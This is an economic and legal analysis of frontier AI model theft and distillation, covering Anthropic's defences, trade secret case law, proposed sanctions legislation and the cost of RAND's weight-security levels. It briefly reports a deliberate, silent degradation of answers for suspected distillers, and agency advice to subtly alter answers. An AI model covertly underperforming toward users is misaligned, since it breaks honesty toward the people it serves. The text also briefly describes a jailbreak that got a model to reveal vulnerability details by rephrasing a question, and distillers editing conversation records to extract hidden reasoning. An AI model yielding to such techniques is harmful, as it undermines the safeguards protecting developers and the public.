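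These defenses also burden honest customers, some of whom had to rewrite their software. Anthropic says the classifier blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a hidden restriction that made the model less effective when the company's systems flagged someone as possibly using it to develop a competing model. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a customer who gets a poor answer can't easily tell whether the restriction caused it.

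Restrictions on the strongest models are harder to interpret. Instead of selling its Mythos model to everyone, Anthropic gave it to selected partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) reports that the programme was extended in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Limiting access to a few known customers also protects well against distillation, but Anthropic's stated reason was the danger of cyberattacks. Its later public release of Fable 5 supports that explanation, because it would probably have withheld that model too if fear of copying had been the main motive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) confirms that one distillation campaign reached a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

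Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without similar safeguards. The forecast also implies a short commercial lead. A company that limits sales during those months gives up much of the time when it could charge the most.

Developers still sell direct access to their models. The most drastic step would be to offer the models only inside their own products. Lambert argued on Interconnects that developers would do this if distillation were an extreme risk, and predicted that no leading developer would give up direct access any time soon. Ending direct access might not help much. According to the security agencies, Chinese developers also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their staff, and MiniMax distilled Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product.

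### Owning chips and data centres

The earlier argument from complementary assets implies that a developer afraid of copying should acquire the assets a copier would need. Google has the most of these assets, with its own chips, data centres and widely used apps. But it has used its own AI chips since 2015, long before chatbots were distilled. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would design a chip with Broadcom, and said this would let it build what it had learned about models into the hardware. Cheaper computing and a shortage of Nvidia's chips are enough to explain both companies' decisions to design chips.

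Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a planned deal worth about $36 billion in which a separate company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The deal would give Anthropic more control over where its models run, but Google would still design the chips and investors would own them.

Anthropic gets most of its computing from companies that compete with it. It has agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud service over ten years, and Broadcom will supply it with about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027 to 2031. Google's Gemini competes directly with Claude. SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic under the contract with the 90-day exit clause, owns the developer xAI. If Anthropic expected its suppliers to steal its weights, these would be some of the worst companies to choose, since they could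 easily run and sell a copy.

Anthropic may have had no alternative to its cloud suppliers, because few other companies can supply so much computing power. A supplier caught stealing would face lawsuits and lose its other cloud customers. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so stealing Claude would have damaged one of its most valuable assets. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that Amazon's accounts list $8 billion of investments in Anthropic, which are being converted into nonvoting shares. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes more than half of Amazon's record profit in one recent quarter to Anthropic.

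A supplier can evidently hurt a developer without copying its model, even when the supplier owns part of the company. Roytburg cites press reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took this to the White House. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic took it offline. Amazon may have been sincerely alarmed, and some reports suggest that it went to Anthropic first, but it also sells competing models.

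There is little sign that fear of copying has driven vertical integration. Developers that are buying chips and data centres have other obvious reasons to do so, and Anthropic, which has complained about copying more than anyone, rents them from its rivals.

### Asking governments for help

Defences against distillation work badly when only one company has them. Suppose a copier costs Anthropic and OpenAI $100 million a year each and can learn equally well from either company's model. If only Anthropic spends $60 million blocking it, the copier switches to OpenAI's model and Anthropic has wasted the money. If both spend $60 million, each ends up $40 million better off. Anthropic made the same point in October when it urged other developers to adopt similar defences, and 许 reports that it complained that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing.

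This gives developers a reason to cooperate. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Some of those companies had seen the same distillers on their own services, which helped Anthropic identify them. In September, the security agencies recommended more such sharing. They also advised developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect a distiller, so that the copied data is less useful.

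In April, about two months after Anthropic first reported distillation that breached its terms of service, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memorandum on the practice. Fudan University describes the memorandum as a response to the growing controversy within the American AI industry. By July the Commerce Department was raising the developers' complaints with Chinese regulators.

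In June, Anthropic wrote to the Senate asking for help against Alibaba, partly because export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). In a July statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei asked for tighter controls on selling chips to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He said his main fear was an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI, and that protecting American companies from competition had never been his goal.

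All three measures could still raise Anthropic's profits. A copier with fewer chips can serve fewer customers, which lowers s. Safety tests cost a large company a smaller share of its sales than they cost a small one. The best evidence for Amodei's account of his motives is that he opposed a ban on companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which some American officials were reportedly considering. The ban would have removed Anthropic's cheapest competitors from much of its home market. Amodei argued that it would do nothing about misuse, because criminals would ignore it.

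Chip controls might also encourage copying. Lambert pointed out that buying another company's answers is a way to get more computing power, and much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. A Chinese developer with plenty of chips could generate more of its own training data. Anthropic counters that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. The controls could both make distillation more attractive and limit what a distiller can do with the results. The government announced further restrictions on chip sales in November.

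Anthropic has asked the government for protection, but the government has also acted against the company. When Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on how the military could use Claude, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. That was in March 2026, a month before the White House memorandum. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other companies' models. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market came the same month. It was an export control, the same kind of power that Anthropic wants Washington to use more firmly on chips.

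The two disputes show that a developer can lose more to its own government than to a modest risk of theft, though neither was about copying, and the government did not make its help against distillers conditional on Anthropic giving way. In the worked model, an AI model earns a steady profit for a year. Three weeks off the market costs about 6% of that profit if customers don't make up for it by buying more later, while a theft risk of 0.05 costs less than 4%. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought such orders could make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model. Foreign customers may also prefer a supplier that Washington can't switch off.

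Investors seem to have taken the disputes calmly. At the end of July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* that Anthropic differed from the rest of the industry on nearly every policy question, from open weights to the Pentagon, and was still the world's most valuable startup.

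## What the law can do to keep a stolen model off the market

American law already provides some of the protection that developers have asked Washington for. Courts and agencies can imprison a thief, make a copier pay damages, stop its goods at the border or cut off its suppliers. These powers protect the return on a training run only if they keep the copier from selling to the customers who provide most of the developer's revenue, and do so while the model is still worth selling.

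### Criminal charges

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing a trade secret a federal crime. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly took a secret for the benefit of someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that this would harm the owner. The maximum prison sentence is ten years, or 15 if the defendant meant to benefit a foreign government. Intent to benefit a foreign government is hard to prove. In the case over Google's chip designs, the judge threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions but kept those for ordinary trade secret theft.

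A conviction punishes the thief but does not automatically take the copy off the market. Prosecutors struggle to try anyone who stays abroad. They charged seven employees of Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, with stealing from Motorola Solutions. One pleaded guilty and the other six are fugitives, according to Motorola Solutions' *Hytera Continues to Use Stolen Trade Secrets*. Hytera itself, which had customers and assets in the United States to protect, pleaded guilty in January 2025.

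### Motorola v. Hytera: damages for sales abroad

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a secret can sue without waiting for a prosecutor. It has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret and that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. The owner only has to show that these claims are more likely true than not, which is a lower standard of proof than in a criminal case. The court can order the defendant to stop and to pay damages, which it can triple if the theft was wilful and malicious.

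Motorola's suit against Hytera shows how much a company can recover in such a case. In *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, described the two companies as the main competitors in the world market for two-way radios. After failing for years to develop a high-end digital radio, Hytera hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia, who brought thousands of documents and Motorola's source code with them. Between 2010 and 2014, Hytera launched radios that worked just like Motorola's. Hytera's code had the same small errors as Motorola's, in the same places.

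Motorola sued Hytera in 2017, and in 2020 a jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million. The trial judge cut the award to $543.7 million because the jury had counted some of Hytera's gains twice. On appeal, Hytera admitted the theft but argued that it should not have to pay for sales outside the United States.

The appeals court let Motorola recover Hytera's foreign profits under trade secret law but not under copyright law. American trade secret law applies to conduct abroad if someone commits "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows, which was enough to make it liable for its worldwide profits. The court upheld $135.8 million in compensation and $271.6 million in punitive damages. American copyright law covers foreign sales only if they stem from an infringement in the United States. The engineers had downloaded the code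 from a database with copies on servers around the world, and Motorola could not prove that they had used the copy in Illinois. Motorola therefore lost the foreign part of its $136.3 million copyright award, and the court expected the award to shrink by perhaps nine tenths.

AI developers may keep copies of their weights in several countries. If a hacker copied a model from a data centre in Europe, the developer might still recover the hacker's profits on worldwide sales, as long as the hacker had done something in the United States to further the theft, such as marketing the model.

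No federal appeals court had decided this question before, and courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, do not have to follow the ruling, although a federal trial court there had already cited the same reasoning with approval. The Chicago court refused to rehear the case, according to Maslon's *Court Ruling Extends Reach of the DTSA* (2024). Some scholars think the ruling went too far. Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit’s Motorola Decision* (2024) argues that it conflicts with the Supreme Court's caution about applying American law abroad. Clifner (2026), in *Hyter-ritoriality*, argues that the "offense" is improperly acquiring the secret and doesn't include every later use of it. On that view, trade shows held years after the theft would presumably not count, but copying weights from an American server still would.

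The method of calculating damages also suits AI. A victim can claim either the thief's profits from the theft, or its own lost profits plus the thief's other gains, including the research costs the thief avoided. For Motorola, the second method gave $86.2 million in lost profits and $73.6 million in avoided research costs, or $159.8 million in total. A company that stole the weights of a model that cost $2 billion to develop might have avoided $2 billion of costs before selling anything. But courts award avoided costs only if the theft harmed the owner beyond its lost sales. The appeals court found such harm because Hytera had used the secrets in its own products, which made the secrets less valuable to Motorola.

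Motorola took much longer to collect money from Hytera than to win its case. Hytera deleted stolen documents instead of handing them over, presented fabricated evidence about its research costs and delayed its royalty payments. By January 2026 it had paid $258 million in civil damages, according to Jiemian's *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case*. In the criminal case, a judge put Motorola's lost profits at $214 million but ordered no additional restitution because Hytera's civil payments already covered them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million*. Motorola has appealed and wants more than $200 million in restitution, according to the Chicago Sun-Times (2026).

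Motorola has already received more dollars than it lost. But if it lost the profits ten years before the payments, on average, and could have earned 8% a year on the money, the $258 million it received was worth only about $120 million at the time of the losses. Motorola also had to pay for years of litigation.

The delay would hurt an AI developer far more than it hurt Motorola. Motorola waited three years for a verdict, while a frontier version on OpenRouter loses half its revenue share in about twelve weeks. The trial court refused to ban Hytera's radios permanently and instead ordered Hytera to pay Motorola all its profits from them. The appeals court told the trial court to reconsider, and in September 2025 a judge found that Hytera was still using the secrets. A developer would need a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant within weeks if the owner is likely to win and would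 otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. The order would work best against an American cloud company hosting the stolen model, because such a company has assets in the country and little reason to defy a judge.

### Import bans and sanctions

Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, ban imports that involve unfair competition. The owner of a trade secret must prove the theft and show that the imports injure or threaten an American industry. Customs officers then stop the goods at the border, so the owner doesn't have to collect money from anyone. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on railway wheels that a Chinese company had made with a stolen process, even though the theft took place entirely in China.

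This power is of little use against a model. In a 2015 case about digital files for dental braces sent from Pakistan to Texas, the same court ruled that the Commission can ban only physical articles. A company that sells a stolen model's answers over the internet imports nothing that customs can stop. The Commission could perhaps ban a robot or a server with the stolen weights installed, but its cases usually take well over a year, and by then many buyers would want a newer model.

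The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, provides for sanctions without a trial. The president must identify foreign people and companies that knowingly took part in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. A company identified this way faces at least five of the act's sanctions, which include freezing its American assets and cutting it off from large American loans. The president can waive the sanctions in the national interest.

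Such sanctions could do more than a lawsuit to keep a copier out of the American market. If the president froze a company's assets, Americans could no longer pay it, and foreign banks might also refuse its business for fear of trouble with the U.S. government. But the Act covers only trade secret theft, so it might not apply to distillation. A company that sells only at home and borrows from local banks also has little to fear from the Act.

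### Micron and Fujian Jinhua: stopping the copier's suppliers

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what a company can buy. American firms need a licence to supply anyone on the list, and so do many foreign firms that sell products containing American technology. To list a company, officials need only reasonable cause to believe that it has acted, or might act, against American national security or foreign policy. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others in South-East Asia because of a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. The department did not say that any of them had done so, but it will presume against granting licences to supply them.

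The clearest case of the list stopping a copier is that of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company with state backing. It was building a factory worth more than $5 billion to make DRAM, the working memory in computers, and had hired UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop the technology. According to American prosecutors, former employees of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary took Micron's designs to UMC for use in the project.

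Micron sued both companies in California in December 2017. They responded with patent suits in China, and in July 2018 a court in Fujian province temporarily barred Micron from selling some of its products in the country. Courts in a copier's home country can therefore make the victim lose sales that the copier could not have won by competing.

In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, arguing that its output would endanger the American companies that supply memory for military systems. Prosecutors announced criminal charges a few days later. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers from the factory, UMC suspended its work, and Jinhua's plan for mass production collapsed.

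The criminal case took much longer. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Micron settled with UMC in 2021 and with Jinhua in 2023. In February 2024, a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua after a trial without a jury, ruling that prosecutors had not proved their case. By then the export restrictions had been in force for more than five years, and the acquittal did not take Jinhua off the list.

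The list did for Micron in days what a court might never have done. Its low standard of proof made this possible, but also lets the government ruin a company that a court later finds not guilty.

Three things limit how far the Jinhua case applies to AI. Jinhua needed specialised American machines to make chips for sale, whereas a company with stolen weights may already own enough computers to run the model, or may be able to rent computers abroad. Chinese AI developers also faced tight controls on advanced chips before anyone proposed listing them for copying, so a listing would take less away from them. Finally, a listing does not forbid Americans to buy from the company, so a listed developer could keep selling access to its model unless the government also imposed sanctions.

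The government also has reasons unrelated to theft for not adding a company to the list. In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration had still not added them by June 2026 because it did not want to increase tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. An investor therefore can't assume that the government will use the list whenever a developer's model is stolen.

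### Stolen weights

The weights of a closed model are a good example of a trade secret. They are valuable partly because competitors don't have them, and developers take obvious steps to guard them. A developer that left its weights on a poorly protected server would have a weaker case, so spending on security also strengthens a developer's legal position.

The developer would still have to prove that a competitor was running its model, which is difficult if it can see only the model's answers. It can make this easier by hiding marks in the weights that survive copying and that it can detect later. These marks would serve the same purpose as Motorola's coding errors.

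Trade secret law protects a developer much less once a thief has put the weights on the internet, because information that everyone has is no longer secret. The developer can still sue the thief, but it can sue a company that downloads the weights only if the company knew, or should have known, that they were stolen. Judges may also disagree about how long a file can stay online before it stops being secret.

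Copyright would help because it continues after publication, and websites usually remove a file quickly when a copyright owner complains. Meta used such complaints against copies of Llama after the leak in 2023. But it is unclear whether anyone owns a copyright in weights, since American law protects only works with a human author. A developer could argue that its staff made creative choices when they selected the data and designed the training, but a computer calculated the billions of numbers in the file, and nobody chose any of them for expressive reasons. The ordinary software that trains and runs the model is easier to protect, but a thief may not need it.

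### Why distillation fits the law badly

Most of the copying that developers have reported is distillation, which is much harder to fit into existing law. Sokhansanj (2026) gives the fullest account of the difficulties in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. Sokhansanj argues that distillation itself is not theft, though some of the ways companies gain access to models may be illegal.

Copyright covers a developer's code, but a distiller copies the model's answers without seeing the code. Those answers generally have no human author, so nobody holds copyright in them. Sokhansanj thinks Congress should not change this, because AI companies would then control what people do with text the companies did not write.

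A trade secret claim is weakened because the developer sells its model's answers to anyone with an account. The best argument for the claim is that someone using thousands of coordinated accounts can learn things about a model that no ordinary customer could. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife v. Newman*, where the defendants used software to collect a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website. Sokhansanj replies that those quotes came from a private database and that the case also involved copied software code. Federal law also permits reverse engineering.

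When Sokhansanj wrote in July, there was no evidence that distillers were obtaining a model's full private reasoning, and he accepted that such evidence would change the case. Anthropic has since reported that distillers edited conversation records to make Claude output its normally hidden reasoning. A claim based on that reasoning looks considerably stronger, because Anthropic had tried to keep it from customers.

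Distillers usually break the developer's terms of service, but those terms bind only the people who agreed to them. The developer may have no contract with a company that bought the model's answers from a reseller, and almost certainly has none with someone who downloads the distilled model. The developer would also have to prove its losses and then collect from a company that may have no assets outside China.

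That leaves the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people do not break this law merely by using information for a forbidden purpose if they are allowed to see it. A paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers therefore probably does not break it. But returning under a false name after Anthropic has closed the customer's account is much more like breaking in. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who got past the login of a public website by entering other people's details. Sokhansanj considers this the most promising legal route. However, it would punish the use of fake accounts and might not stop anyone from selling a model the distiller had already trained.

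Sokhansanj would rather help developers share information about fake accounts than give them new property rights. He argues that AI companies have learned from published research, open-source software and other people's writing, and should not be able to stop everyone else from learning from them. His argument weakens the case for treating distillation as theft, but it does not show that distillation leaves investment unharmed, because legal competition can also reduce the return on a training run.

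### The case for a new law

Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (2026) that neither the hacking law nor trade secret law is likely to withstand a coordinated campaign by companies with links to a foreign state. The remedy proposed in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

The bill avoids the question of who owns a model's answers. As introduced in April, it defines a "model extraction attack" as using a closed model without permission to build or improve another one, by evading access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms of service that forbid it. Officials may infer the purpose from the pattern of requests, such as many accounts acting together. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to identify the foreign companies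 that had carried out such attacks and publish a list of them. The president could freeze their American assets. A committee of officials would also have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, but only those identified after the first assessment, so the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 would not trigger a vote.

The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the bill partly because it thinks Chinese developers use distillation to get around chip controls. Maldonado wants four changes. Breaking a company's terms of service should not be enough to justify sanctions, because companies write their own terms and can change them at any time. The government should publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names, since much of that evidence would come from the company's competitors. Congress should explicitly protect open-source work, academic research and security testing. The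 executive branch should publicly explain how the government's own AI projects comply with the same standards.

With those changes, Maldonado and Sokhansanj differ fairly little. Both want to punish fraud and leave distillation itself legal. Sokhansanj accepts sanctions as a possible tool, although he expects them to work better as punishment than as prevention. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, also wants sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but thinks the government already has the powers it needs. He expects that ending the campaigns would slow Chinese developers without stopping them, because they do serious research of their own.

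The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A newer and much milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct a federal standards agency to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Representative Pat Harrigan, believes that China is deliberately staying six to 12 months behind while American companies pay for the expensive research, because it can copy them for 5% to 10% of the cost. If he is right, copying also reduces how much the followers invest, and a law that stopped it might lead them to spend more on their own research.

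### How much revenue the law can protect

A law can protect most of the return on a model by keeping copiers from selling to the customers who provide most of the profit, even if it can't stop them elsewhere. This kind of market segmentation protected West German companies when the Stasi stole their technology.

Suppose a share w of the developer's profit comes from customers the copier can't sell to, such as American banks that would never risk buying a stolen model. The copier can sell to everyone else and takes 80% of the profit the developer would have made from them. Its share of the developer's total profit is then

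s = 0.8 × (1 − w)

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a $2 billion run earns $0.5 billion a month for a year and there is a 50% chance that someone steals the weights at the end of month 3. Without the risk of theft, the most profitable run would cost $4.5 billion.

| Share of profit from protected customers (w) | Copier's share of later profit (s) | Expected loss on a $2bn run | Most profitable size of run |
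|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | $1.8bn | $2.2bn |
| 50% | 0.40 | $0.9bn | $3.3bn |
| 80% | 0.16 | $0.36bn | $4.0bn |
| 95% | 0.04 | $0.09bn | $4.4bn |

The risk of theft cuts the optimal size of a training run by half if the law protects none of the developer's profit, but by about 12% if it protects 80%. The law can have this effect without making theft less likely.

The developer also has to avoid cutting its prices for protected customers. In the earlier pricing example, it charges $1 for a request that costs it 60 cents, and a copier with plenty of chips can charge as little as 75 cents. Before the theft, the developer made $40 on 100 requests. If the copier can reach every customer, the developer has to match the 75-cent price and makes only $15. If 80 of the requests come from protected customers, it can keep its $1 price, lose the other 20 requests and still make $32. If it can also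 offer the 75-cent price to unprotected customers alone, it makes $35. But a discount for customers in Brazil, for example, is worth offering only if American companies can't easily buy through a Brazilian reseller.

A developer loses no current revenue when a stolen copy of its model is sold only where the developer has no customers. Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude in China. If a company stole the weights and sold access there, Anthropic would still lose the chance to enter that market later, and the copier could use its Chinese profits to develop a better model or subsidise lower prices elsewhere. The immediate danger is in countries where both companies can sell. In Europe, Japan and other rich markets, the developer could sue under local trade secret laws, but it would have to do so country by country.

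Large companies' caution may protect a developer more than its lawyers do. A judge could order a bank to stop using a model that runs in hundreds of its internal systems, so the bank may avoid a supplier it suspects of selling a stolen model long before any court decides the case. A student who wants a cheap chatbot has much less to lose. How well the law protects a developer's sales may therefore vary between customers within a country as well as between countries.

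Several things could reduce the protected share, the most serious being publication of the weights. If a thief posts them online, any company can download them and run them privately, and the developer may never find out. Large cloud companies would probably refuse to host a model widely known to be stolen, but small companies abroad might host it.

A copier can also sell through third countries. Resellers let Chinese developers use Claude without Anthropic knowing who they were, and similar networks could sell a stolen model's answers to American customers under another name. Someone who buys an app from a company in Malaysia may not know which model produces its answers. The Commerce Department can add such intermediaries to the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed, but their owners can set up new ones.

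Finally, a company might use a stolen model only internally, for instance to write software or design products. There is then no sale of the model for a court or customs officer to block. If the company makes physical goods, the ruling on railway wheels suggests that the International Trade Commission could ban their import, but the developer would have to prove that the stolen model had helped to make them. The developer's loss depends on what the company would have done without the stolen model. If a carmaker would have paid $20 million a year for Claude, Anthropic loses the profit on that contract. Anthropic loses nothing from a carmaker in a country where it refuses to sell, unless the cars' software competes with an Anthropic product.

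## The cost of high security and who can afford it

A developer that can't rely on a court to undo a theft can try to prevent it. Good security lowers the chance of theft, but it costs money, slows researchers down and can delay the next model. Some of these burdens are about the same for a small developer as for a large one, so security may affect who builds frontier models as well as how much they spend.

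### Five levels of security

In its report on model weights, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A second login check besides the password; a cloud provider's guarded data centre |
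| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disloyal staff | Very few people with access to the weights; elite outside testers |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; the protection the US requires for top secret intelligence |

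SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. Linwei Ding was a Google employee when he took the company's chip designs, so SL3 is the lowest level meant to stop someone like him.

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought that SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, a developer could pay for SL5 and still lose its weights. A purely commercial developer might sensibly stop at SL3 or SL4 anyway, because rival companies and criminals are more likely to take its customers than a foreign intelligence agency is, unless the agency passes what it steals to a company.

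Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a conference talk, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. This is an informed guess, because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. But the estimate is now 18 months old, and developers don't publish their levels.

### What SL5 would involve

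RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, that some of the work would take years, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for the parts that take longest. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

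To stop such an attacker, the developer would train its best models on a network with no connection to the outside world. It would keep the weights in a more restricted part of that network, called an enclave, where only approved code can run and a physical limit on outgoing data makes copying the weights out impractical. The rooms would need radio shielding and double-doored entrances, and two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times.

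Many of these rules conflict with how developers work now. Each enclave must be in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. Researchers also could not write and test code interactively inside an enclave.

Selling access to the model is even harder. RAND called for more research into how a developer could serve customers while meeting SL5, and Thiergart's talk left open whether it could serve them at all. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, which would earn more from using the model internally than from selling its outputs. For a developer that depends on sales, meeting SL5 could eliminate most of the profit it is meant to protect from theft.

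The Task Force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They have to start early because chipmakers need years to add security features, and buyers can influence a chip only while its maker is still designing it. Developers may also need the government's help to vet staff, because a private employer can't investigate people as thoroughly as a security agency. Thiergart considers ordinary government clearances too slow for the industry, which also employs many foreign researchers in positions it can't easily fill with Americans.

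### Why nobody knows the price

None of the leading developers seems to publish what it spends on protecting weights, and neither RAND nor the Task Force gives a price for its security levels. Part of the reason is that there is no standard product to price. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the common security standards were not designed for AI training, so developers have to improvise. New standards are being developed, and RAND was due to present one for SL3 at a workshop organised by NIST, the federal standards agency, according to the agency's agenda (NIST, 2026).

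The closest thing to a price for SL5 comes from an essay published by IFP, an American think tank, which says full-scale SL5 data centres would require "tens of billions" of dollars. But that appears to be the full cost of the data centres, most of which a developer would have to pay anyway, so the extra cost of making them secure could be much smaller.

RAND's SL3 includes the top level of CMMC, the American defence department's cybersecurity certification for contractors. When the department proposed its rules in 2023, it estimated that the extra requirements of the top level would cost a small contractor about $2.7 million to introduce and $490,000 a year to maintain, and a larger contractor about $21 million and $4 million a year. A frontier developer could easily afford these sums, but they exclude the lower levels of the certification and everything specific to AI.

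Companies with a lot to protect have much higher total security budgets. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, said in 2019 that it spent about $600 million a year on cybersecurity. A developer aiming at SL4 or above could therefore plausibly spend $1 billion a year, though this figure is only an illustration. That spending would add between 8% and 14% to the yearly cost of the large data centre that Epoch AI analysed, which is $13 billion if the computers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

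Delays from security construction could cost more than the construction itself. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. The estimate concerns waits for permits and grid connections, but a year spent adding shielding would presumably cost a similar amount. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Developers are ordering data centres now, so those that wait to see how serious theft becomes may have to pay more to add security afterwards.

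### A bill that hardly depends on size

Much of the spending on high security is fixed. An isolated building costs about the same whether the developer keeps one model in it or ten. The same team can vet staff and test defences for every model, and the work of designing a secure chip doesn't grow with the number of customers.

If security costs $1 billion a year, it takes 50% of revenue at a company with annual sales of $2 billion and 2% at a company with sales of $50 billion. This share can fall quickly as a developer grows. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Half a year of this security would have taken 42% of its revenue in the first period and 3% in the second.

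The larger company also has more to protect. In the earlier worked model, reducing the chance of theft was worth $1.44 billion, which would justify spending $1 billion on security. A developer earning a quarter as much would gain only $360 million from the same reduction, so it should accept the risk and train a smaller model. Like a fixed loss from theft, the cost of security does not in itself change the best size of training run for developers that do pay it.

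The cost of lost productivity grows with the size of the company. Thiergart thinks dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would be prohibitively expensive for AI developers. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and such rules waste a tenth of it, the developer loses $1 billion that doesn't appear in its security budget. A developer that spends $500 million on research would lose $50 million. Small developers are therefore at the greatest disadvantage in paying for buildings and equipment, and may be at no disadvantage in adopting rules about who can talk to whom.

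### Sutton's argument about market size

The problem may persist even as the AI market grows. A larger market could let more companies afford the fixed costs, but the economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why this sometimes doesn't happen. Sunk costs are those a company can't recover if it leaves the market. Some, such as the cost of a basic factory, depend on technology. Others are endogenous, meaning that companies choose how much to spend, as they do on advertising and research, to attract customers from one another.

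In a textbook model, customers spend S a year in total, and n similar developers compete by choosing how much to sell. Each earns S/n² a year before fixed costs. If S is $100 billion and each developer has annual fixed costs of $4 billion, five developers can just break even. If security adds $1 billion to each developer's fixed costs, five would all lose money, so only four can survive. If the market then grows to $400 billion and fixed costs stay at $5 billion, eight can survive. But if the developers respond to the bigger market by raising their fixed spending to $20 billion each, still only four can survive.

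Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, larger markets tended to have more competitors of significant size, but in industries with heavy advertising, a few large companies kept a big share even in large markets.

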